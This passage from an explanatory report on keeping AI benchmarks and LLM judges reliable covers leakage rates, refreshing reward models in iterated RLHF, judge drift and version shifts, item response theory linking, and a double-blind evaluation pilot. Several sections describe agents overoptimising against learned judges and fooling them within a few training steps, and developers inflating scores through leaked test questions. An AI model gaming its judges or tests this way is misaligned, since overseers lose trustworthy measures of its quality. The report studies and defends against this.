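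Drawing new tasks from the same incomplete list does not stop the leak. The evaluator has to change the list itself, by adding kinds of work it had neglected. In the model, it learns about these from outside, for example from users' complaints about failures that the tests missed. Each round it finds one gap and moves a fraction ρ of the test's weight towards it. What the developer learned earlier then goes out of date at the same rate, and leakage levels off at

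k / (k + R)

where *k* is the number of tasks revealed per round and R is ρ multiplied by F, or roughly the number of tasks' worth of weight that the evaluator corrects each round. If it reveals 4 tasks per round and corrects a tenth of the weight on 400 tasks, R is 40 and leakage stops at 9%. If it corrects only a hundredth, leakage stops at 50%.

This formula does not include the length of a round. Quarterly rounds slow the leak compared with monthly rounds, but if the evaluator also makes only one correction per quarter, leakage ends up at the same level. To keep it at 10%, the evaluator must correct nine times as many tasks as it reveals.

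In the model, correction reduces the weight of all old tasks equally. An evaluator that can identify the exposed questions and retire those first should do better. But it can't retire a whole kind of work, such as coding, just because developers have noticed that it is tested.

### How many tasks to reveal per round

Revealing fewer tasks slows the leak but makes scores noisier. If a model's scores on different tasks have a standard deviation of *s*, the variance of its average over *k* tasks is about *s*²/*k*. Truong and colleagues add this to the long-run leakage and find the *k* that makes the total smallest:

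k* = sR / (√R − s)

With *s* = 0.5, the best number is about 3.4 when R is 40 and about 4.7 when R is 80. An evaluator who corrects twice as much can therefore reveal about 40% more. The next table shows the two parts of the total for R = 40.

| Tasks revealed per round | Variance | Leakage | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.250 | 0.024 | 0.274 |
| 2 | 0.125 | 0.048 | 0.173 |
| 3 | 0.083 | 0.070 | 0.153 |
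| 4 | 0.063 | 0.091 | 0.153 |
| 10 | 0.025 | 0.200 | 0.225 |
| 40 | 0.006 | 0.500 | 0.506 |

If R is no larger than *s*², the total keeps falling as *k* rises. The evaluator then corrects so little that developers will learn its list anyway, so it may as well reveal everything and get a precise score.

The formula is a poor guide to the actual number. In Truong and colleagues' simulations, it gave 9.7 tasks where the best number was 3, and 11.5 where the best was 34, though they note that in the second case a wide range of values did almost equally well. A bigger problem is that the total adds a variance to a percentage as if a unit of each were equally bad. At the supposed optimum of 3.4 tasks, the score has a standard error of 27 points out of 100, which is too large to rank similar models. That figure assumes *s* = 0.5, the largest possible value for scores between 0 and 1, but with *s*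 = 0.2 the formula recommends a single task and the standard error is still about 20 points.

Choosing the acceptable noise first is more practical. With *s* = 0.2, a standard error of 5 points requires (0.2/0.05)² = 16 tasks per round. Keeping leakage at 10% then requires R = 144, which means correcting more than a third of 400 tasks every round. Testing all models on the same tasks helps because a hard set lowers every score, so its effect partly cancels out in comparisons.

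Few evaluators can correct that quickly. Truong and colleagues note that HELM, a public collection of language model benchmarks, added only about 20 benchmarks in five years, although researchers published hundreds every year. At HELM's rate of four a year, an evaluator that runs one round a year and reveals 16 tasks would end up with 80% leakage. It would do better to reveal less, for example by running the models on its own machines so that developers never see the tasks.

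### Refreshing the judge during training

The theory for judges concerns how much quality an agent gains if its judge changes during training. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* found that under reinforcement learning, true quality follows

R(d) = d(α − β ln d)

where *d* again measures how far the agent has moved from its starting point, and α and β depend on the judge. (R here is the gain in quality, not the correction rate.) Suppose the developer divides the same distance into *k* equal stages and trains a new judge for each, using fresh human feedback on the agent's latest answers. Each stage covers a distance of *d*/*k*, so the total gain is

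k × (d/k) × (α − β ln(d/k)) = d(α − β ln d) + βd ln k

The refreshes add βd ln *k*, so each doubling of the number of judges, *k*, adds the same amount. If each judge costs *c* in the same units as quality, the net benefit is greatest at *k* = βd/c. The refreshes leave the α term unchanged, so they don't reduce errors from selecting on random noise.

This prediction assumes that α and β are the same for every new judge and that the distances add up. According to the paper, it can hold only up to some maximum number of stages. If it held for any number, a developer could get unlimited improvement by always stopping at the peak, training a new judge and continuing, since every stage would add the same gain.

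*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) reports an experiment with four such rounds. The agent was a language model with 410 million parameters, and its judges were learned scorers with 70 or 160 million. A scorer with 7 billion parameters took the place of human raters. In each round, the agent answered 1,000 instructions, the large scorer labelled the preferred answers, and a new small judge learned from these labels before training resumed.

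The judges became harder to exploit with each round. With the first judge, true quality collapsed once the agent had moved far enough, but with later judges it stayed positive at the same distance. Gains shrank after the third round for most methods, and some overoptimisation remained after the fourth. The shrinking gains are consistent with the logarithmic formula, under which the fourth judge adds about 42% as much as the second, but Wolf and colleagues did not test it.

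The method of updating the judge mattered as much as the frequency. Judges trained on preferences from every round so far did better than judges trained only on those from the latest round. With the smallest judges, averaging all the past ones was no better than using the newest. The agent's starting point mattered too. Agents that restarted from the original model each round improved steadily. Agents that continued from the previous round's model often failed to recover from earlier overfitting, and their average true score did not rise above zero in the third and fourth rounds. Prolonged training had made their answers less varied, so the new judge had a narrower range of answers to work with.

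The log formula assumes this kind of continuation, but with stages short enough to end before much damage is done. The agents in this experiment trained for 6,000 steps per round and had often passed their peak before the judge was replaced. A developer should refresh the judge before quality starts to fall, and keep an earlier version of the agent in case they notice too late. The models were tiny by current standards, so the number of useful rounds may differ for larger ones.

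### Judges that age without being attacked

A judge can also become less accurate because the models it marks have changed, even if nobody has optimised against it. In *On the Shelf Life of Finetuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025) made nine judges by training each of three language models, with 8 to 24 billion parameters, in three different ways. Each judge had to pick the correct one of two solutions to a difficult mathematics problem. The judges learned from the solutions of older models, which were right about 25% of the time, and then marked those of newer models, which were right about 45% of the time.

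All nine judges were less accurate on the newer models' solutions, by 0.9 to 6.2 points. Some of this drop may have occurred because the newer solutions were harder to judge. Comparing old and retrained judges on the same solutions is a better measure of what replacing a judge achieves. Judges trained on the newer solutions were 0.3 to 7.6 points more accurate on them than the old judges. On the older models' solutions, the new judges scored between 3.3 points lower and 2.1 points higher than the old ones, so an evaluator can use them for both without losing much accuracy.

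Judges may not need to be fully replaced. Singh and colleagues also trained the old judges further on the newer solutions. For two of the three models, this was less than 1 point worse than starting again. For the third, starting again was 3.3 points better.

New questions caused larger losses in accuracy. In 17 of 18 comparisons, the judges were 2.1 to 10.2 points less accurate on problems that had not appeared in their training than on new solutions to familiar problems. An evaluator that replaces its questions should therefore test a trained judge on the new ones before using the judge's scores.

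The study used weak and strong models to stand in for old and new ones, so despite its title, it does not give a shelf life in months. It also covered only mathematics. A general model that judges from a prompt has not been trained to judge on answers from a particular generation of models, so it may age differently. It makes sense to retest any judge when a clearly stronger model enters the evaluation, regardless of the date.

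### Fixed dates, random dates and triggers

A fixed schedule is easy to plan and announce, but it doesn't adjust for the number of submissions, which might be 5 one month and 400 the next. A developer that knows the date can also save its most heavily tuned model for the last day the old judge is in use.

Random timing prevents this but can be wasteful. Suppose an evaluator wants to replace a judge every four rounds on average. It could use a fixed schedule, give each round a 25% chance of a replacement, or choose each interval at random from three, four and five rounds. All three require the same number of replacements in the long run.

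| Timing | Average number of earlier rounds with the same judge | Maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Every four rounds | 1.5 | 3 |
| Random interval of three to five rounds | 1.6 | 4 |
| 25% chance each round | 3.0 | no limit |

Deciding at random each round whether to replace the judge doubles the average exposure, because some judges stay for a long time. With a 25% chance of replacement per round, one judge in ten lasts more than eight rounds. Slightly varying a fixed interval makes the replacement date hard to predict, with little downside. Neither method helps against a model in training, which doesn't plan ahead and only responds to the rewards it gets.

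With a trigger, the evaluator changes questions or judges when there is evidence of damage. To decide when to replace a judge, the evaluator regularly compares the proxy score with a reference score on the same answers and checks whether the gap has grown too much. The evaluator should measure that growth from the start of training, because one judge may be stricter than the other. Dwork and colleagues' budget can serve as a trigger for questions, since it runs down only when public and hidden scores disagree. Developers who don't overfit use little of it, so their test lasts longer.

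Random variation can also trigger a replacement. Suppose the two judges mark 200 answers right or wrong and disagree on 15% of them. The gap between their average marks then has a standard error of about 2.7 points, or 1.4 points with 800 answers. If the evaluator replaces the judge whenever the gap has grown by more than two standard errors, there is a 42% chance of at least one needless replacement over 24 checks. A threshold of three standard errors reduces this to 3%, but the evaluator then doesn't act until the gap has grown by 8 points with 200 answers, or 4 with 800.

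The average gap between the small judge's scores and the large scorer's can be small even when the gap is large among the highest-scoring answers, which influence training most. Wolf and colleagues therefore compared the full distributions of the two sets of scores. The mismatch shrank at first, then grew every round as the agent moved further from its starting point. A simpler check is to compute the gap separately for the top tenth of answers.

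The CIFAR-10 result suggests that a drop in score on a new question form isn't always due to overfitting. To check, the evaluator can also give both forms to a control model that has had no contact with the old one. If the agent's score drops by 9 points and the control model's by 6, exposure to the old form probably accounts for only about 3 points of the agent's drop.

Triggers miss mistakes that the reference judge shares with the proxy, because these don't widen the gap between their scores. An evaluator should therefore combine a trigger with a maximum term, like the legal limits on auditors' terms. It should also keep the reference scores private, or agents may start to fit the reference too.

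### Setting an interval

An evaluator can estimate a reasonable starting interval between changes from its submissions, leakage, noise and costs, though no single formula covers all of this. The example below uses invented figures for a hidden test of 1,000 yes-or-no questions.

1. Count every scored submission, including private variants and other accounts. Suppose the busiest developer makes 10 a month.
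2. Work out what each submission reveals. If the questions go to the developer's own system, treat them as exposed after one use. If the developer sees only an overall score, the majority-vote attack gives a worst case. It takes about one submission for every 20 questions to inflate a score by 5 points, so this test could allow 50 submissions, or five months.
3. Measure how quickly scores actually inflate, using new questions and a control model. Scores are noisy, so average over several models and months. Suppose the result is 1 point a month.
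4. Compare the harm with the cost of replacement. If a replacement costs C and each month of use adds *h* to the monthly harm, an interval of T months costs C/T + h(T − 1)/2 per month on average. This is lowest at T = √(2C/h). If new questions cost $20,000 and the evaluator would pay $2,500 to remove one point of inflation for a month, the best interval is four months.
5. Use the shorter of the two intervals, here four months, and vary it slightly. Check the gap every month and replace the questions early if it passes the threshold.

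Because of the square root, a wrong estimate of inflation changes the best interval fairly little. If inflation is really four times as fast as estimated, the best interval is two months instead of four. After each replacement, the evaluator can compare old and new scores again and update its estimate.

The same calculation works for a judge in a training run, with training steps in place of months. The checks have to start early, because most of the judges that scored Wang's smaller model were being fooled within 25 steps.

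## What does rotation cost in comparability and public scrutiny?

Suppose a developer's model scores 70 in March and its next version scores 66 in June, after the evaluator has drawn a new set of questions and replaced the judge. No one can tell from the two scores alone whether the new version is worse or whether it faced harder questions or a stricter judge.

The evaluator can change one thing at a time if it has kept the March answers and can still run the March model. The scores in this table are invented.

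| Model | Form | Judge | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | March | March | 70 |
| March | March | June | 67 |
| March | June | June | 62 |
| June | June | June | 66 |

The June judge scores the same answers 3 points lower than the March judge, and the June form lowers the March model's score by another 5. The new version is therefore 4 points better than the old one, although it scored 4 points lower. It would have scored about 74 with the March form and judge.

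The last two rows are enough to compare the models, because both models answered the same questions and had the same judge. The form still has to be long for a precise comparison. If exactly one model is right on 20% of the questions, the 4-point gain has a standard error of 3.1 points with 200 questions and 1.4 points with 1,000.

Developers often withdraw old models, and an evaluator that tests a model through a company's interface has no copy of its own. If the old model is no longer available, the evaluator has to link the two forms of the test through questions that appear on both.

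### Linking two forms

Exam boards link forms with item response theory, which models the chance that a candidate answers a question correctly. The formula used earlier to calibrate a question bank was its simplest version. The standard two-parameter version is

P = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−a(θ − b)</sup>)

where θ and *b* are again the model's ability and the question's difficulty, and *a* is the question's discrimination, or how sharply the chance of success rises with ability. A model one unit above a question's difficulty has a 73% chance if *a* is 1 and an 88% chance if *a* is 2. When *a* is 1, the units are called logits.

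The probabilities depend only on the difference between θ and *b*, so adding 5 to every ability and every difficulty would not change them. The evaluator therefore has to choose a zero point each time it calibrates a form. If it sets zero at the difficulty of the average question, a score of 0.5 in March and a score of 0.5 in June represent different levels of ability whenever one form is harder. The evaluator can use anchor questions to measure how far the zero point has moved, because their true difficulty should be the same in both rounds.

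Here is an example with five anchors. An answer key marks both forms, so the judge plays no part, and *a* is 1 throughout.

| Anchor | Difficulty on the March scale | Difficulty on the June scale | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −1.0 | −1.4 | 0.4 |
| B | −0.2 | −0.7 | 0.5 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| D | 1.1 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| E | 1.6 | 0.2 | 1.4 |

Anchors A to D look 0.4 logits easier on average relative to the June form, so the June form is 0.4 logits harder. If all the other questions on each form have that form's average difficulty, the June model's score of 66% corresponds to an ability of 0.66 logits on the June scale. Adding 0.4 gives 1.06 on the March scale, which corresponds to a score of 74% on the March form.

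Anchor E has become much easier than the others, perhaps because it leaked. Including it would raise the average difference to 0.6 and the June model's equivalent score to 78%.

In practice, five anchors are far too few. If 20 different models take each form once, the estimated change in a medium-difficulty anchor's difficulty between forms has a standard error of about 0.6 logits. At a score of 70, a link through five anchors then has a standard error of about 6 points, compared with about 2 points for a link through 40. With so few models, the evaluator couldn't be sure that anchor E had leaked, since it is only about 1.6 standard errors from the other anchors.

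### An offset for each judge

The same approach can correct for judges. Patel, Rezende and McClain (2026), in *GIM*, present a benchmark of 820 reasoning problems from Meta, most of them with a rubric. They convert each score into logits, *y*, and fit

y = a(θ − b) + γ + noise

where γ is the judge's leniency. The offsets of the five judges add up to zero, so a positive one means that a judge is more generous than the panel's average. The fit used more than a million judge scores for 53 configurations, nearly all of them a model with a particular thinking setting.

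The judges' average marks differed by up to 8.2 percentage points. An evaluator that replaced the strictest judge with the most lenient could raise a model's score by about 8 points without any change in the model. With these differences in strictness corrected, a single judge's results placed models within about 0.13 logits of the full panel's estimate on average, and at most three places away in the ranking.

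That is accurate enough to place a new model roughly on a leaderboard that spans about 3 logits, but not to separate neighbouring models. The published 95% intervals of about ±0.05 logits understate how far a change of judge can move a model's score.

Item response theory also works when models have answered different questions. GPT-5.4 returned no usable answer in 2.3% of attempts at its highest thinking setting, which put that setting's plain average below that of the next-highest setting. When Patel and colleagues treated those answers as missing instead of wrong, the order reversed. For the same reason, an evaluator can retire a question and still use the old ability estimates. But the method changes little if all the models answer nearly the same questions. On GIM, plain averages and estimated abilities correlated at about 0.99.

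Using one offset per judge assumes that a judge is equally lenient with every model, so it can't correct the favouritism that Awuni and colleagues found judges show towards models from their own family. Since the offsets are relative to the panel's average, they also can't correct any error that all five judges share.

Judges may also use a rating scale differently. On a scale from 1 to 5, one judge might use every rating while another gives only 3, 4 or 5, and adding a constant would not make their ratings interchangeable. Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, therefore use a version of the theory with a threshold for each rating:

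P(rating ≥ k) = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−α(θ − β<sub>k</sub>)</sup>)

Here θ is the quality of the answer, α is how sharply the judge distinguishes between answers, and β<sub>k</sub> is the quality at which the judge has an even chance of giving a score of at least *k*. To test whether a judge is stable, Choi and colleagues add typing errors, line breaks and synonyms to its prompt. They treat any larger rewrite as a new instrument that needs its own test, so by their standard an evaluator that rewrites its judge's prompt between rounds has changed the judge.

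### When a new version of the judge comes out

Evaluators often replace a judge with the next version of the same model, assuming the newer one is similar but stricter. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, tested this assumption with three pairs of open-weight models. The old and new versions scored the same research proposals, taken from another group's data set based on machine learning conference submissions. Since the proposals didn't change, any systematic difference in scores had to come from the judge.

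| Change of judge | Average shift, in standard deviations | Rank correlation between versions | Share of the top 30% that changed | Tied pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | 0.33 more lenient | 0.61 | 37% | 18% |
| Gemma 3 to 4 | 0.11 stricter (may be chance) | 0.51 | 39% | 26% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2 | 0.45 more lenient | 0.18 | 59% | 86% |

Some of this turnover would have happened anyway, because the judges' answers were partly random. Switching to the new version changed more of the top 30% than running the same version twice did, by 12 points for Qwen, 35 for Gemma and 14 for Mistral.

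The three judges changed in different ways, which the average shift does not show. Qwen became more lenient with weak and strong proposals alike, so adding a constant corrects most of the shift in its average score. Gemma became 0.80 standard deviations stricter with weak proposals and 0.43 more lenient with strong ones. No single constant can correct both changes, so the evaluator has to have the new judge rescore the old answers. The new Mistral gave 93% of the proposals the same score, which made its scores useless, although it still wrote specific comments on each proposal and listed more defects in flawed proposals than in sound ones. It would have passed an automatic check that the judge returns a valid number.

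One offset per judge worked well in GIM because GIM averages each model's scores over hundreds of problems, so a judge's reversals on individual answers largely cancel out. Zhang and Yang instead looked at which individual proposals a judge would select. For Qwen and Gemma, even a straight-line conversion from old scores to new ones explained less than 8% of the variation in how single proposals moved. So an evaluator can use an offset to adjust a model's average, but not to decide which of two answers is better. With a change like Gemma's, even averages become misleading, because strong models gain and weak ones lose.

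Giving both versions of the judges the same extra facts about each proposal didn't help much either. It narrowed the gap between them by at most 0.14 standard deviations.

Zhang and Yang recommend a trial of about 200 judge calls before a new version's scores count. The old and new judges mark a fixed set of answers, some good, some with known flaws and some ordinary. The evaluator then asks three questions in order:

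1. Do more than half of the new judge's scores fall on one value, or does it barely separate good answers from flawed ones? If so, don't use it.
2. Do the two versions rank the answers less consistently than either version does when run twice? If so, score the old answers again or keep the old judge.
3. Do the versions put more than 10% of the answers on different sides of the pass mark? If so, convert the scores.

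The team set these thresholds after seeing much of its data, so the rule needs testing on other judges. Two later trials on commercial models give it some support. GPT-5.5 was 0.45 standard deviations stricter than GPT-5.4 on the trial answers, and under the rule the scores should be converted. On the larger set of proposals, the shift was 0.73, and conversion reduced pass/fail disagreement from 33% to 19%. A DeepSeek replacement was more lenient than the judge it replaced.

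The trial set has to resemble the real work. Gemma's shift was 0.30 on the trial proposals but 0.11 on the larger set, while GPT-5.5's shift was larger on the real work than in the trial. The new Mistral behaved normally when it reviewed code instead of proposals, so a judge that passes a trial on one task may fail on another.

### Has the judge changed, or the system?

A developer that monitors its own product faces a similar problem. If the average score of a customer service assistant falls from 7.4 to 6.8, the assistant may have become worse or its judge may have become stricter. The judge can become stricter even if nobody replaces it, because the company that runs a commercial model may update the model without changing its name.

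Frozen answers can separate the two causes here as well. Suppose the judge also marks 200 frozen answers every week, and their average falls from 7.2 to 6.9. Those answers can't have become worse, so a change in the judge accounts for about 0.3 of the 0.6-point drop, and changes in the assistant or its questions account for the rest. If the frozen answers had kept their old average, the judge probably wouldn't have caused the drop.

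The stored answers need occasional updating so that they cover the range the assistant now produces. A judge that has become harsher only with weak answers will look unchanged on a set of strong ones. An evaluator can avoid unannounced updates to the judge by running an open-weight model from its own copy. Zhang and Yang froze their judge's weights this way and warn that even a dated version of a commercial model doesn't guarantee unchanged weights.

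### Anchors are the most exposed questions

An anchor question can link forms only if it is repeated unchanged across them, so agents see it more often than any other question. With a bank of 2,000 questions and 200-question forms, an ordinary question appears on about one form in ten, while a permanent anchor appears on every form.

A leaked anchor also does more harm than an ordinary leaked question, which raises only the scores of models exposed to it. If several developers learn the anchors, the anchors will look easier, and the calculation will adjust scores as if the rest of the form had become harder. This will raise every model's linked score, including the scores of models whose developers learned nothing. The evaluator may not notice, because anchors that all leak together still give consistent results.

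The evaluator can limit this by retiring anchors quickly. March and June might share one set of anchors, and June and September another, so that each anchor appears only twice. But the errors in the links between rounds then accumulate. If each link has a standard error of 2 points, a comparison across twelve links has a standard error of about 7 points.

Fixed models are usually a better anchor than fixed questions. An evaluator can store several open-weight models and run them on every new form on its own machines. Their weights can't change, nobody else sees the questions, and no question has to appear twice. If the stored models average 5 points lower on the new form, it is about 5 points harder for models like them. Each stored model must be older than the forms it links, because otherwise it may have trained on one of them. The stored models also become too weak to be useful as new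 models improve. A model whose ability is three logits below the difficulty of a typical question answers only about 5% of such questions correctly, so its scores reveal little about how hard the form is for frontier models. The evaluator therefore has to add newer models and run them alongside the old ones for a few rounds.

Fixed answers used to check a judge are less exposed, because the agents never need to see them. But an evaluator that uses a commercial model as its judge sends the hidden questions to that model's developer, which may also have a model in the ranking. GIM relies on agreements that forbid the companies from training on this data.

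### The case for and against hidden questions

Keeping questions secret hides them from agents, but it also prevents critics from checking them for faults. OpenAI found serious faults in 82 SWE-bench Verified tasks because it could read the tasks and their tests. If both had been secret, a developer would have known only that its model had failed.

In one of GIM's published problems, a user asks for a paragraph explaining a problem in polymer chemistry to a friend who turned down a PhD in the subject to become a coal miner. The rubric penalises answers that explain the basics or compare the chemistry to mining, and four leading models scored 0.10 out of 1 on average. GIM's guidelines require every problem to have a single, objective answer. Because Meta published this problem, a developer could reasonably object that its answer depends on taste. If one of the 205 problems that Meta keeps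 private were equally debatable, it would go on lowering scores without anyone outside the evaluation team knowing.

Hidden questions also give the evaluator more discretion. The evaluator could retire questions that a paying client fails, or choose a judge that favours the client's style, and outsiders would see only a new version of the test. Rotation makes choosing questions and judges routine, which gives the evaluator more chances to choose badly or dishonestly.

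The argument for secrecy is that published questions end up in training data. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 analysis that found strong evidence of leaked test questions in about half of the 31 models it examined, and newer work showing that leaks inflate scores more in larger models.

GIM is a compromise between secrecy and public scrutiny. Meta kept all 820 problems private until it had scored the first models, then published 615. Those models could not have trained on any of the problems, and they did not do systematically better on the 615 than on the rest. If future models do, publication is the likely reason, so GIM may eventually show how much keeping problems private affects scores. This is close to the experiment suggested earlier for comparing public and private questions.

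Meta's planned threshold for reviewing models may be too low. Meta intends to review any model whose public and private results differ by more than two standard errors, which is about 0.12 logits by a rough calculation from the published intervals. The median difference among the first models was about 0.13, so that threshold would have flagged around half of them.

### Delayed release and outside audit

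An evaluator that rotates its questions can publish each form after retiring it. Outsiders can then check it for errors, and the evaluator can correct old scores. To prove that it hasn't altered the questions, the evaluator can publish a cryptographic hash of the form before the test. A hash is a short code computed from the text, and anyone can later check that the released questions produce the same code.

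Because questions are published only after a delay, a developer may lose customers over a faulty question months before it can read that question. Anchor questions and others still in use have to stay hidden longer, even though errors in them affect more than one round.

An outside auditor can examine a random sample of the hidden questions without publishing them. The auditor could also hear appeals by re-marking a developer's disputed answers and reporting only whether the evaluator was right. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) notes that key AI companies have committed to giving outside evaluators access to their operations. Evaluators who keep their tests secret could reasonably give auditors similar access. The pollution audits in Gujarat suggest that evaluators should not choose and pay their own auditors.

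### Google DeepMind's double-blind pilot

Ordinarily, before an outside evaluator can test a commercial model, either the evaluator has to reveal its prompts to the developer or the developer has to hand over the model's weights. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 27 August 2026) announced a test of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite that was meant to avoid both.

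The test ran in a secure enclave, a part of a computer that encrypts everything in its memory with keys that exist only inside the chip. An open-source program called PySyft managed the process:

1. One party starts the enclave on a rented machine. It can switch the enclave off but gets no other special access.
2. The enclave issues a signed hash of the software it is running, and both parties check that this is the software they expect.
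3. The developer uploads the model and the code that runs it, and the evaluator uploads its prompts and test code.
4. Each party reviews the other's code. Either may black out sensitive parts, provided that a program confirms that those parts use only approved functions, which cannot send data out.
5. When both have approved, the enclave runs the test and sends the results to the parties they have agreed on.

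The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit, ran one test with prompts from AILuminate's reserve set, which no model had ever processed. The prompts covered subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm, and AVERI's staff assessed the answers. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran another test with its own prompts about content that would be harmful in Singapore.

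| | Google DeepMind | Evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Could see | Could not see |
| Prompts | Could not see | Could see |
| Model's answers | Could not see | Could see |

According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, this was the first time two organisations had protected real secrets from each other in this way. A 2024 trial with Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute had used only public material.

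The evaluators still had to trust Google to some extent. An enclave protects its users as long as the cloud provider and the chip manufacturer don't collude, and the cloud provider was Google, the company that was not supposed to see the prompts. Google's services also signed and verified the report on which software was running. The evaluators couldn't inspect all the code that ran Gemini, because removing the proprietary parts would have taken too much engineering work. Trask and colleagues disclose these limits and report that AVERI accepted them. The arrangement still protects the prompts much better than sending them through an ordinary interface and relying on Google's promise not to keep them.

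Scaling up the procedure will take work, since the pilot's model was small enough for a single graphics processor and the largest models need clusters. Encryption slows computing by less than 5%, and Trask and colleagues say that legal agreements and code review are now the main obstacle. They don't report any scores, so the pilot shows that the procedure can work but not whether Gemini does worse on prompts that Google has never seen.

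Double-blind testing would be especially useful for anchor questions, which could then appear in every round without the developer seeing them. The developer could still learn something about the answers from repeated scores, so the evaluator would also have to limit submissions.

Double-blinding makes a test harder to scrutinise. The public still can't see the prompts, and the developer can no longer check the marking. If AVERI's staff had wrongly classed a harmless answer as dangerous, Google would have had no way of knowing. A double-blind test therefore needs an independent auditor even more than an ordinary private test does.

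### The price of a new question

Good questions take a lot of work to produce. Each of GIM's problems took about 11 person-hours, and the full set took roughly 9,000. Specialists had to write an original problem that at least two of three leading models failed, work out the answer and, for most problems, break it down into criteria. Two rounds of review followed. Producing 200 new questions of this kind every month would take about a dozen people working full-time.

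Linking the forms takes comparatively little compute. Running one model on all of GIM and marking its answers with a single judge takes about 76 million tokens, so a form of 200 similar questions would take about 19 million for each stored model. Testing a new judge takes only a couple of hundred calls.

The cost of questions also affects how often an evaluator should replace them. The earlier example, with 1,000 yes-or-no questions, assumed that a new set cost $20,000 and gave an interval of four months. If each question took 11 hours at $50 an hour, the set would cost $550,000, and the same formula would give 21 months. But that test could safely allow only 50 submissions, so the evaluator would have to limit each developer to about two a month to keep the questions that long.
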